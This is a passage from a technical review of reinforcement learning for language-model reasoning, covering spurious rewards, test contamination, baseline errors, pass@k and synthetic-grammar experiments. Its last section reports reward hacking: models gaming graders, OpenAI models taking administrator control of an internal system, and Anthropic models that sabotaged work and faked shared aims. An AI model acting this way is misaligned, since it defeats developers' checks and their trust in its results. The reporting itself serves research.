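This table is hard to explain without leaked questions. A model that was merely good at guessing how mathematics questions end should also have completed some of the newer ones. Qwen2.5-Math-7B even gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama, but its score on LiveMathBench was only 2.0%.

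Wu and colleagues conclude that spurious rewards help Qwen retrieve answers it has memorized. To test this, they generated arithmetic problems from random numbers and operations, which Qwen could not have seen, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Correct rewards steadily improved the model beyond what the researchers took to be its ceiling before RL. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable improvement, while rewarding every wrong answer quickly damaged the model.

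They argue that this rules out mathematical ability as the explanation and leaves contamination. That conclusion is too strong, because their questions differ from competition problems in more than novelty. Long calculations with decimal answers need different skills, and a habit that helps with one kind of question may not help with the other. AIME 2025 is a closer comparison, since it was written after the models' training data ended. Shao and colleagues found a clear advantage for correct rewards on that test, while the other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. On AIME 2024, random rewards had added 10.2 points and correct ones 15.3. These results fit the contamination explanation, although AIME 2025 is also a harder test for these models.

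Leaked questions and useful habits may both play a part. Shao and colleagues note that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stays accurate when a familiar question has different numbers, so it has not simply stored final answers. But it stops using code when the same question is told with a different story. The model seems to recognize a type of question and to have learned a way of answering it.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines Qwen2.5's internals and hypothesizes that RL with spurious rewards overrides the model's general reasoning pathways in favour of retrieving "stored answers". Such probing could show how memorized answers come to dominate on leaked questions. It would not explain the improvement other teams have found on questions the model has never seen.

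### Model strength and entropy

Chen and colleagues found that random rewards also improved models outside the Qwen-Math family. Without clipping, an 8B Llama model distilled from R1 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, before its training broke down around step 150. It also improved with clipping. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which is weaker and may have been trained on the same test questions, did not improve as much. When they trained on harder problems from past AIME contests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B fluctuated without much progress, while the distilled Llama and QwQ-32B improved early on.

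They therefore attribute the benefit to how strong a model is on the given problems. Under random rewards, clipping lowers entropy, concentrating the model's probability on fewer responses. This should help a strong model if its most likely response is usually right, and harm a weak model if its most likely response is wrong. But accuracy also rose in unclipped runs where entropy increased, so lower entropy is not necessary for improvement.

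Chen and colleagues also offer a formula for the damage random rewards do. In a group of G rollouts with n correct ones, the correct rollouts lose an expected

$$\frac{n\,(G-n)}{G}$$

of the total advantage that correct rewards would have given them. (This leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.) With 16 rollouts, the loss is 4 when half are correct and 3 when 12 are. They infer that stronger models suffer less damage and so are more likely to improve.

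However, the loss is also 3 when only 4 rollouts are correct, so among models with accuracy below one half, the weaker ones lose less. A more basic problem is that the formula equals the entire advantage that correct rollouts would have received. Random rewards remove all of it on average, so they don't push the model towards right answers at any level of accuracy. The formula can explain why a strong model has little to lose, but not why it improves.

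The distilled Llama is an imperfect test case as well. Chen and colleagues acknowledge signs of MATH-500 contamination in both its base model and its teacher. Its starting score of 65.6% also looks too low for an 8B model. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reports 84.9% for a distilled model of only 1.5B parameters, with responses of up to 32,768 tokens. A tighter token limit or an unsuitable prompt may have lowered the 8B model's starting score, and training may have helped it cope with those conditions.

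Results on logic puzzles also suggest that the effect is not confined to Qwen. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that spurious rewards improved a Llama model too, but only on two of the puzzle types tested. Llama almost never wrote code before or after training, so coding can't explain those gains. How well a model already suits the task seems to matter more than its family.

### Random rewards at different stages of pretraining

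Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, trained saved pretraining checkpoints of the 7B OLMo-2 model with RL for 500 steps each, then tested them on synthetic grade-school problems. The early checkpoints barely improved, even with correct rewards. Later ones improved with correct rewards but little with random ones. After midtraining added more task-focused text, some runs with random rewards also reached high scores. Because the problems were synthetic, leaked answers cannot fully explain these results.

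One of their experiments separates the model from the responses it learns from. Mao and colleagues took a checkpoint from the end of pretraining and another from 5 billion tokens into midtraining. They collected responses from each, assigned random rewards, and trained both checkpoints on exactly the same responses and rewards. They repeated this 16 times for each combination:

| Source of the responses | Checkpoint in training | Score before | Average score after | Best run |
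|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 3.1% | 9.5% |
| End of pretraining | Early midtraining | 13.5% | 18.0% | 80.0% |
| Early midtraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 5.4% | 14.0% |
| Early midtraining | Early midtraining | 13.5% | 27.2% | 57.0% |

The midtraining checkpoint gained more than the other checkpoint from both sets of responses. Since both checkpoints trained on the same responses, something about the midtraining checkpoint itself made it easier to improve.

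The best run is a poor guide to the typical result, though. In the second row, one run reached 80%, so the other 15 must have averaged about 13.9%, almost exactly their starting score. Mao and colleagues define a model's "reachability" as the highest *expected* score that a permitted kind of training can achieve, yet they often illustrate it with the best run. Picking out that run requires the correct answers to the test, which random rewards were supposed to exclude.

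A stranger experiment replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept an instruction to solve the problem, show the reasoning and give a final answer in a set format. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When the instruction was also removed, no score went above 23%. Random tokens cannot have taught the model arithmetic, so perhaps the instruction prompted a way of working that the model already knew, and some runs happened to reinforce it.

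These results also make the flat OLMo2 curves in *Spurious Rewards* less conclusive. The tests differed, and an experiment with few random-reward runs could easily miss an effect that appears only in some runs. But random rewards are still a poor way to train OLMo2 if most runs gain nothing.

### Gains from a bad starting score

An improvement can look large because the starting score was too low. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics benchmarks before any RL. It averaged 38.2% when they gave it only the question, 26.5% with Qwen's own chat template and 0.0% with DeepSeek's R1 template. They suspect that Qwen's developers pretrained it on questions followed directly by answers, which would make the bare question the most familiar prompt.

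They then ran RL on the 1.5B version with each prompt. The model started at 33.1% with no template, 24.2% with Qwen's and 7.9% with DeepSeek's, but with suitable training questions it reached about 40% in all three cases. The gain was therefore about 7, 16 or 32 points, depending on the template. With DeepSeek's template, much of the apparent gain from RL came from undoing damage done by the prompt.

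The choice of training questions mattered less when the template suited the model. With Qwen's template, training on grade-school problems nearly doubled the 1.5B model's accuracy on the much harder tests. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that RL was reinforcing reasoning the model could already do, since it could learn little new mathematics from the easy problems.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven popular papers on RL for language models, including *Spurious Rewards*, against Qwen's official scores and other standardized tests. In most of the papers, the scores reported for models before RL were substantially too low. Some models scored worse after RL than the original model did when tested properly.

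*Spurious Rewards* shows how much this matters. The next table compares the same final scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 70.8% after random rewards and 78.5% after correct ones, with different measurements of the untrained model. One measurement comes from the standardized tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues. Another comes from the Spurious Rewards team's *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, where adding meaningless placeholder text to the question raised the score 19.4 points above the result with Qwen's default prompt.

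| How the untrained model was tested | MATH-500 score | Apparent gain, random rewards | Apparent gain, correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default prompt | 49.4% | 21.4 points | 29.1 points |
| Standardized test | 64.3% | 6.5 points | 14.2 points |
| Opening sentence about Python | 64.4% | 6.4 points | 14.1 points |
| Placeholder text | 68.8% | 2.0 points | 9.7 points |
| Question only | 69.0% | 1.8 points | 9.5 points |

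Measured against the best baseline, nearly all of the improvement from random rewards disappears, while about a third of the improvement from correct rewards remains. The comparison is rough because the teams used different software and token limits, and a better prompt might also help the trained models. Still, a 2-point gain from random rewards over a well-prompted model is much less puzzling than a 21-point gain.

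DeepSeek-V3-Base probably did not have the same problem. Liu and colleagues found that, given a bare question, it tended to continue the text and seldom answered. The R1 template made DeepSeek and Llama models more likely to answer, but Qwen2.5 answered most reliably without it. A replication that trains Qwen with the R1 template can therefore show a large early improvement with no close counterpart in R1-Zero.

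### One run on thirty questions

AIME has only 30 questions a year, so one question is worth 3.3 points. If a model has a true accuracy of p and takes a test with n questions, the standard error of its score is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a model with 30% accuracy, this gives a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 30) = 0.084, or 8.4 points, so a rough 95% interval runs from 14% to 46%. The standard error of the difference between two such models, tested independently, is 8.4 × √2 = 11.8 points. One model would need to lead by about 23 points, or seven questions, for chance to be an unlikely explanation. On MATH-500, the standard error at the same accuracy is only 2 points.

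The formula includes random variation from both the choice of test questions and the responses the model samples. Repeating the test with new random seeds reduces only the variation from sampling. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine models with 20 seeds each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between seeds, with the largest variation on small tests. They recommend at least ten seeds for a test like AIME.

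Other choices that papers often don't report can matter as much. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that changing the sampling temperature moved scores by up to 15 points, and that running the same model on different computing clusters moved its AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points. They also found that short token limits lowered scores by cutting responses off.

Liu and colleagues reported a gain of 27 points on AIME 2024 after their 27-hour run, but most of it disappeared when Hochlehnert and colleagues retested the model over ten seeds. The reported score was 43.3%, with a standard error of 9 points. In the retest, the trained model scored 28.0% and its base model 20.7%, a gain of only 7 points. On AIME 2025 there was almost no gain, with 8.8% for the trained model and 8.7% for the base. Chance may not explain all of the gap between the trained model's two AIME 2024 scores, because Liu and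 colleagues always took the most probable next token, while Hochlehnert and colleagues sampled responses at random.

Testing one model with many seeds also doesn't show how a second training run would have turned out. The OLMo-2 runs that ended anywhere from no improvement to 80% had the same starting model and recipe. Repeating the training takes far more compute than repeating the test, so researchers skip it more often.

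The reported gains from spurious rewards changed between write-ups. In Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, co-author Nathan Lambert gave gains of 15.8 points for random rewards and 19.8 for the format reward. In the paper, the gains were 21.4 points for random rewards and 13.8 for the format reward. The team may have changed its settings between the two, but a ranking that reverses so easily deserves little weight.

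### Which early conclusions survive

The basic claim that RL with correct rewards improves small base models survives. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested several of the early replications under common conditions, with three seeds for MATH-500 and ten for AIME:

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 64.6% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| After SimpleRL-Zoo's training | 77.9% | 14.0% | 4.3% |
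| After Open-Reasoner-Zero's training | 83.9% | 19.7% | 15.7% |
| Qwen's own instruction-tuned version | 77.1% | 12.3% | 7.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, base | 64.3% | 20.7% | 8.7% |
| After SimpleRL-Zoo's training | 76.9% | 22.7% | 10.7% |
| After Dr. GRPO training | 79.4% | 28.0% | 8.8% |
| Qwen's own instruction-tuned version | 82.9% | 15.7% | 10.7% |

Of these runs, Open-Reasoner-Zero gives the strongest evidence of better reasoning on new problems. Its gain on AIME 2025 is hard to attribute to leaked questions, and it also beat Qwen's instruction-tuned model on that test. The other runs improved on MATH-500 but little or not at all on AIME 2025, so they are much weaker evidence.

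Claims that further RL improves distilled models hold up less well. Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement in most of the 1.5B models they retested. DeepScaleR was the clearest exception, with scores rising from 28.7% to 37.0% on AIME 2024 and from 22.3% to 30.3% on AIME 2025.

RL can improve some Qwen models on familiar tests with hardly any correct feedback, but this does not hold as a general conclusion. Under those conditions, a poor prompt, a useful habit and leaked questions can all produce gains, so any of them could explain the success of a new reward or algorithm tested only on Qwen2.5-Math and MATH-500.

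Leaked answers are less of a problem for conclusions about reasoning behaviour. Gandhi and colleagues ran their priming experiment on Countdown rather than a public mathematics test, and Zeng and colleagues' result for Mistral-Small-24B does not depend on the reflection already present in Qwen. But neither finding was checked against a random-reward control. *Spurious Rewards* measured the use of code, not self-correction, so "wait" might also become more common in a Qwen model trained with random rewards.

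R1-Zero's rise from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024 is too large to be noise. Even if both scores had come from single attempts at the 30 questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 10 points. But DeepSeek reported no random-reward run on V3-Base, so outsiders cannot say how much of the 62-point gain random rewards would have produced. They also lack V3-Base's training data, so they cannot check how many of the questions it contained.

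## Experiments where the pretraining data are known

RL made reflection more common in models that already reflected occasionally. It is harder to determine whether RL can also build a reasoning strategy that the base model lacked. RL might only increase the frequency of responses that the base model could already produce, which is called sharpening. To tell the two apart, researchers need to know what the base model had learned, but developers rarely publish their pretraining data. Several teams have therefore pretrained small models from scratch on data they could inspect in full.

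### The pass@k dispute

The evidence for sharpening comes mainly from pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by RL, including Qwen2.5 and Llama models that Zeng and colleagues had released. The RL models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. A distilled model, by contrast, beat its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can add new ways of reasoning, while current RL stays within what the base model can do.

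Zeng and colleagues had found the opposite in Mistral-Small-24B. On two competition benchmarks, the RL version beat the base model by 13 to 30 points at every k up to 128. This doesn't directly contradict Yue and colleagues, who did not test that model. Mistral-Small-24B was also the model whose verification and backtracking had risen from almost nothing during RL, so it may have had more to learn.

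Nvidia's ProRL, which trained a distilled 1.5B model for an unusually long time, also reported solving problems that its starting model could not solve even with many attempts. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with ProRL, later tested ProRL's models with thousands of attempts per question. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, the trained model solved 96% on a single attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. The trained model kept its lead on three other kinds of puzzle. Across about 3,400 questions, a later ProRL model solved 48 that the starting model never did, but lost 175 that the starting model had solved. Some of these changes must be due to chance, because a model that solves a question only once in several thousand attempts could easily miss it if tested again, but chance alone would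 not produce so many more losses than gains.

### Why pass@k cannot settle it

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a test has three problems and RL changes the success rates as follows:

| Problem | Success rate before RL | Success rate after RL | Pass@256 before | Pass@256 after |
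|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 0.01% | 20% | 2.5% | 100% |
| C | 2% | 0.01% | 99.4% | 2.5% |
| Average | 4.0% | 36.7% | 67.3% | 67.5% |

Average pass@256 hardly changes, although RL has brought problem B within reach and put problem C out of reach. Whether B looks new also depends on k. With 50,000 attempts, both versions of the model would almost certainly solve all three problems. Wu, Xuan and colleagues point out that a language model gives every possible response some probability above zero, so a solution can be "new" only in the sense that it used to be too rare to find in practice.

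This turnover happens in real runs. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed Qwen2.5-Math-7B through 20 passes over its training questions. The model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number. Much of the loss came after the fifth pass. From then until the last pass, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When the team updated the model only on questions it had failed in all eight rollouts, pass@256 ended above the base model's on the harder benchmarks.

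Some correct answers may also be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading responses to the hardest AIME problems their base model solved. Excluding one unclear case, five of the six problems had at least one response with valid reasoning. They also saw the same crossover in programming, where a guess almost never passes the tests. Guessing therefore probably explains little of their result.

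Researchers can disagree about how to interpret the same results. In Bangera and Gupta's *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9% during RL. They read this as proof that "the knowledge was already there", but others would read the increase as a sign that the model had learned something new. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that, within 64 attempts, a base model could solve all 29 grade-school problems that RL had fixed. That is a weak test, because the base model already solved those problems 23.5% of the time on a single attempt.

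### A grammar with known rules

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided these problems by inventing a task whose rules they knew completely. Their grammar has 20 symbols, and each symbol expands into one of up to three strings. Three of the rules are `a → qs`, `q → nd` and `s → iq`. Expansion can turn `a` into `qs`, then `nds`, then `ndiq`. Contraction applies the rules in reverse, turning `ndiq` into `qiq`, then `qs`, then `a`.

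They pretrained a small 12-layer transformer on random chains of such steps. Each step applied exactly one rule, so the model never saw a step that combined two. They then trained it with GRPO to contract a long string back to the symbol it came from. The reward was 1 if the response ended with the right symbol and each step began with the string the previous step had produced, and 0 otherwise. The reward did not depend on whether the steps obeyed the rules.

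Responses could be at most 256 tokens long. On level 1 problems, a solution with one rule per step fits within this limit. On level 2 it is one step too long, on level 3 two steps too long, and levels 4 and 5 are harder still. To solve anything above level 1 reliably, the model has to find shortcuts. RL used only levels 1 to 3. The pretrained model rarely solved the harder levels, even with many attempts at each of 16 test problems per level:

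| Level | Solved by the pretrained model, 64 attempts | Solved by the pretrained model, 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 6.25% | 18.75% |
| 3 | 0% | 6.25% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% |

After RL, the model solved problems from levels 4 and 5 within 16 attempts. Zero successes in 1,024 attempts still allows a success rate of up to about 0.3% on any one problem, so the solutions may have been extremely rare rather than impossible. But the model didn't have to find them on the hardest levels during RL, because it could discover shortcuts on easier problems, where some rollouts succeeded, and then combine them on harder ones. This gets around GRPO's inability to learn from a question that the model always gets wrong.

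Because they knew every rule, Abdulsalam and colleagues could also check each step the model wrote. Some shortcuts were macros, which combine a sequence of contractions into one step, such as qiq → a. Others applied independent contractions at the same time, such as ndiq → qs. Early in RL, successful responses consisted mostly of single-rule steps. Macros became more common from around iteration 5,000 and overtook single-rule steps near iteration 12,500. Parallel contractions followed later. By the end, most macros were ones the model had used before, which suggests it had built up a repertoire rather than finding a new shortcut each time.

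The paper's main text says the model is given only the string to be contracted, but an appendix says it is also given the target symbol. If it is, it could jump straight from the string to the target, and the audit would count this as a valid macro because every string in the test does contract to its target. But the model reuses the same macros on different problems, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

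### Why wrong answers helped

Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning (RFT), which samples responses in the same way, keeps the correct ones and trains the model to imitate them. RFT improved faster at first, then levelled off while GRPO kept improving. The RFT model tried plenty of shortcuts, so it did not lack exploration, but many of those shortcuts broke the rules of the grammar.

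The difference comes from what each method does with failures. Suppose n of the G rollouts in a group are correct, and some feature, such as a particular shortcut, appears in k⁺ of the correct rollouts and k⁻ of the wrong ones. GRPO makes the feature more likely if

$$\frac{k^+}{n}-\frac{k^-}{G-n}>0$$

In a group of four rollouts, two of them correct, an invalid shortcut might appear in one correct rollout and both wrong ones. The shortcut's rate among correct rollouts minus its rate among wrong ones is then 1/2 − 2/2 = −1/2, so GRPO discourages it. RFT trains the model to imitate only the correct rollouts, including the one with the shortcut. Over many groups, GRPO can therefore filter out habits that appear in correct rollouts without contributing to success, at least when those habits appear more often in wrong ones.

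The researchers then changed the pretraining data, which nobody can do for Qwen2.5 or DeepSeek-V3-Base. When contractions were rare in pretraining, RL never reliably produced shortcuts. When contractions were more common and often came in a row, shortcuts appeared earlier and more often. To find out whether the number of contractions or their order mattered, the team built another dataset with the same share of contractions but fewer in a row. RL on a model pretrained on this dataset produced few shortcuts, so the pretraining data had to include runs of consecutive contractions, not just frequent examples of each rule.

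### Boolean circuits and Qwen3-4B

In the grammar, a macro is a fixed string, so the model could have memorized a list of rewarded replacements. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on simplifying Boolean circuits, using Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained language model about a hundred times larger. They replaced names such as XOR with unfamiliar tokens and used SFT to teach the model what each token did and how to remove one gate at a time. They then used GRPO to reward correct final answers of at most 128 tokens.

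After SFT, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fit within the limit, but it rarely solved the harder ones even with 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at the four harder levels with 16 attempts. All of these solutions used at least one valid macro and contained no invalid step.

The macros also worked with new variable names. One replaces X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) with X, where ⊕ is XOR, and the model applied it correctly in all 20 circuits where it was available. A similar rule, which replaces X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y) with X, had never been necessary during RL, yet the model used it correctly in 7 of 9 circuits. But the model did not use absorption, a different kind of rule that replaces (X ∧ Y) ∨ X with X, in any of the 11 circuits where it would have helped.

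This repeat is less controlled than the first experiment because Qwen3-4B had probably seen Boolean algebra in pretraining. Once SFT had taught it that a token behaved like XOR, it might have drawn on that knowledge. Writing two familiar steps as one is also arguably only a modest new strategy. Still, the model went from solving almost none of the circuits at one level to solving half of them, which is a useful gain. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that RL only picks out complete solutions the model already had.

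### How much pretraining RL needs

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, measured how far RL can take a model beyond its pretraining data. They pretrained 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of synthetic word problems, each requiring 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. To rule out lucky guesses, they counted an answer as correct only if every intermediate step was also correct.

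On problems within the pretraining range, RL improved pass@1 but never pass@128, as Yue and colleagues had found. On longer problems, the result depended on the questions used for RL. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 both on those problems and on ones with 15 to 20 operations. The largest gain was 42%. Training only on easier or much harder problems did not reliably raise it. The researchers conclude that the two sides of the dispute had tested different parts of the same range.

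They also varied the setting of the problems, for instance by moving the same arithmetic from a zoo to a school. When none or only 0.1% of the pretraining examples used the new setting, RL could not transfer the model's skills there. With about 1%, all of them simple two-operation problems, it could, even for problems with 20 operations. Since the total amount of data was fixed, the experiment can't show whether the model needed a certain share of examples or a certain number. For a frontier model, these would be very different requirements, because 1% of the pretraining data could be more than 100 billion tokens.

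Other studies also find that RL needs earlier training to build on, though they disagree about how much. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models had to chain calculations together. If SFT had included two-part examples, RL extended the chains to three to five parts. Without those examples, RL brought no improvement, even though the model could do each part separately. *OMEGA* (2025) likewise reports that RL on separate mathematical skills seldom taught models to combine them, and that accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy. Yuan and colleagues had earlier found, however, that RL could teach such combinations. Abdulsalam and colleagues plausibly attribute this to Yuan's team starting from a large pretrained model that may already have seen similar combinations.

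*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025), by contrast, reports that a model trained with RL on Countdown generalized to longer problems and to arrangements of the arithmetic that had not appeared in training. The model learned shallow, balanced expressions before deep, lopsided ones, and some lopsided ones stayed difficult. A pass@k score would show that more answers were right, but not which kinds of expression the model had learned.

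### RL before and after SFT

Whether RL sharpens may also depend on the order of training stages. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1B model on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them high-quality mathematics, and saved checkpoints along the way. They then trained each checkpoint with RL alone, SFT alone, or SFT followed by RL.

After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to 18%. RL applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint improved both pass@1 and pass@32, which Bansal and colleagues call expanding the model's distribution. When RL followed SFT on the same questions, pass@1 still rose but pass@32 fell slightly. They infer that this sharpening comes largely from the earlier SFT rather than from RL itself.

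The experiment controls the starting model well, but the results don't fully support the inference. SFT had already raised pass@32 a lot, leaving RL less to add, and the two routes ended at about the same pass@32. k = 32 is also small for this purpose. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 48% chance of solving it within 32 attempts, so RL can raise pass@32 substantially just by making such solutions more common. Yue and colleagues also found sharpening in mathematics models trained with RL and no separate SFT stage. Qwen2.5's pretraining may have included enough worked solutions to act like SFT, but nobody can check this without the data.

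Some runs from the earliest checkpoints failed to improve, and the reported results exclude them. On the harder MATH problems, direct RL did worse than SFT. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to pretraining closed that gap. However, a 4B model trained on the original data gained no more from RL than the 1B model had.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, propose a different explanation for the mixed results. They suggest that the model improves on hard problems but forgets easy ones, so the gains don't show in the average. They demonstrate this with a handwritten-digit classifier pretrained on data where some digits were rare. RL on the rare digits improved pass@k at first, but pass@k later declined as the classifier got worse at the common digits. Recognizing digits involves no chain of thought, so this shows only that the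 mechanism is possible, though it is consistent with the reversal that Chen, Zheng and colleagues saw in Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

### Matching RL with fifty problems

The strongest recent case for sharpening comes from a comparison of individual tokens. Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, compared three Qwen base models with versions trained by RL. Given the same preceding text, the base and RL models' top choices for the next token differed at only 1% to 4% of positions, mostly where the base model was uncertain. The RL model's choice was nearly always among the base model's top five.

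They then let the base model write, but replaced its token with the RL model's wherever the two disagreed. Both models always picked their most likely token, so this procedure reproduces the RL model's response, and the accuracies matched exactly. The match therefore doesn't prove their claim that these few tokens cause the whole improvement. A more informative test replaced tokens only where the base model was uncertain, and this recovered all of the gain in one pair of models and much of it in others.

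Small changes at each step can also add up to a response that the base model would almost never write. If a solution depends on ten choices and the base model gives each a 20% chance, it will make all ten with probability 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Other routes may lead to the same answer, but finding every token of a solution among the base model's most likely tokens doesn't show that the model could realistically have written the whole solution.

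Akgül and colleagues also built a cheap substitute for RL called ReasonMaxxer. It samples just once, drawing 20 responses to each of 50 problems, then makes the choices in correct responses more likely and those in wrong ones less likely, but only at uncertain positions. Training cost between $4 and $25. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, it scored 50.2% on MATH-500, compared with 49.6% for Zeng and colleagues' RL model. On Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 70.6%, between Zeng and colleagues' model at 65.6% and Open-Reasoner-Zero at 73.2%.

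These comparisons probably overstate how well ReasonMaxxer performs relative to RL. Both of these 7B RL models scored more than 10 points higher in Hochlehnert and colleagues' retest. The discrepancy is much larger for the RL version of Mistral-7B, which Akgül and colleagues score at 7.6% on GSM8K and Zeng and colleagues had reported at 75.0%. Something in Akgül and colleagues' tests, perhaps the prompt or the way the software extracts answers, evidently lowered the RL models' scores, and it may have lowered ReasonMaxxer's less.

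ReasonMaxxer is also closer to RL than the label "RL-free" suggests. It rewards correct answers and uses the same advantage formula as GRPO, but learns from a single batch of old responses. When Akgül and colleagues trained the 1.5B model only on correct responses, as RFT does, it reached just 39.8%. That agrees with Abdulsalam and colleagues' finding that learning from wrong answers matters.

If the result holds up under better testing, it implies that much of what small Qwen models learn from short RL runs is which of their existing options to choose. ReasonMaxxer discards every problem that the base model always fails, so its success doesn't show whether RL can teach strategies that the base model never samples. But it makes replications on Qwen2.5 and familiar mathematics a poor place to look for new strategies, since a method that cannot create them does about as well as RL there.

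### The price of known data

Researchers who control the pretraining data can test causes that they can only guess at in R1-Zero. They can remove a skill from the data, add a few examples of it, or rearrange the examples, and then compare the effects of RL on each version. Together, these experiments give good evidence that RL can go beyond sharpening when the base model has the parts of a solution and can occasionally combine some of them. Sullivan and Koller propose that the same condition, a task that is partly new to the model, also causes language drift.

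However, the tasks are very different from frontier work. The grammar has a few dozen rules, and the word problems use simple arithmetic. Their difficulty comes from a token limit or the number of operations, whereas a hard problem in mathematics or programming may require an idea that can't be reached by adding more familiar steps. The token limit in the grammar and circuit experiments also rewarded compression, while R1-Zero could use tens of thousands of tokens and learned to write more. These experiments show that RL can build new procedures, but they can't show how much of R1-Zero's improvement came from new procedures.

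Even the developer of a frontier model would find it difficult to apply the same test to it. Abdulsalam and colleagues could be certain that no training example in the grammar combined two rules in one step. A developer can search trillions of tokens of web pages and books for a phrase or a particular problem, but a way of reasoning can appear in many different words. This makes it harder to establish that a strategy was missing from the pretraining data as the data become broader.

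## Training on deliberately flawed graders

In the grammar experiment, a response could break the rules and still earn the reward if it ended with the right symbol. Many graders have gaps like this, which allow reward hacking (earning reward without doing the intended task). Developers have reported reward hacking in their largest runs, sometimes with serious consequences. Researchers who work with small models usually study it by planting a flaw in a grader and checking whether the model learns to exploit it.

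### Reward hacking in large runs

Guo and colleagues document a case of reward hacking with a preference reward model, a network that scores how good a response seems. To judge preferences, they prompt a language model to write its own answer and then pick the better of two others. A response can win this comparison without being more useful. Rule-based checkers for mathematics, like the one DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, are less open to reward hacking. Gupta and Joshi report that at least 99% of the answers such checkers accept are correct.

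Coding agents have far more ways to cheat, because they can often read or change the files that determine their score. Rogero (2026) collects recent cases in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of one benchmark. The coding company Cursor used a model to audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at another benchmark. The auditing model classified 63% of the successes as having retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. These tests used finished models, so they show that hacking is common but not what in training caused it.

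Rogero also describes a case from training itself, in which OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for over two months and eventually gained administrator control. OpenAI patched the flaws and continued training, but within days the models found another way in.

It is unclear whether more capable models hack more often. Of three comparisons Rogero cites, two found that they generally do, though each found an exception in one developer's models. The third found the opposite. Anthropic has written that reducing reward hacking in RL becomes harder as models advance.

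### Two experiments at Anthropic

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that hacking can lead to much broader misbehaviour. According to Golechha, Black and Bloom's *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), the Anthropic team trained models on coding tasks from its production RL. The team told the models about the available exploits either through hints in the prompt or by first training them on synthetic documents, such as invented news articles, that described the exploits.

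The models learned to hack their graders and then misbehaved on unrelated tests. They cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged work and pretended to share their developers' aims. Researchers call this spread from a narrow habit to broad misbehaviour "emergent misalignment". Telling the models during training that hacking was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting, prevented the broader misbehaviour but not the hacking.

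Yudelson and Ivanov write in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* that Anthropic reportedly found it very hard to get Claude to discover exploits without hints or documents. The study is therefore good evidence about what hacking leads to, but weaker evidence about how often hacking would start on its own.

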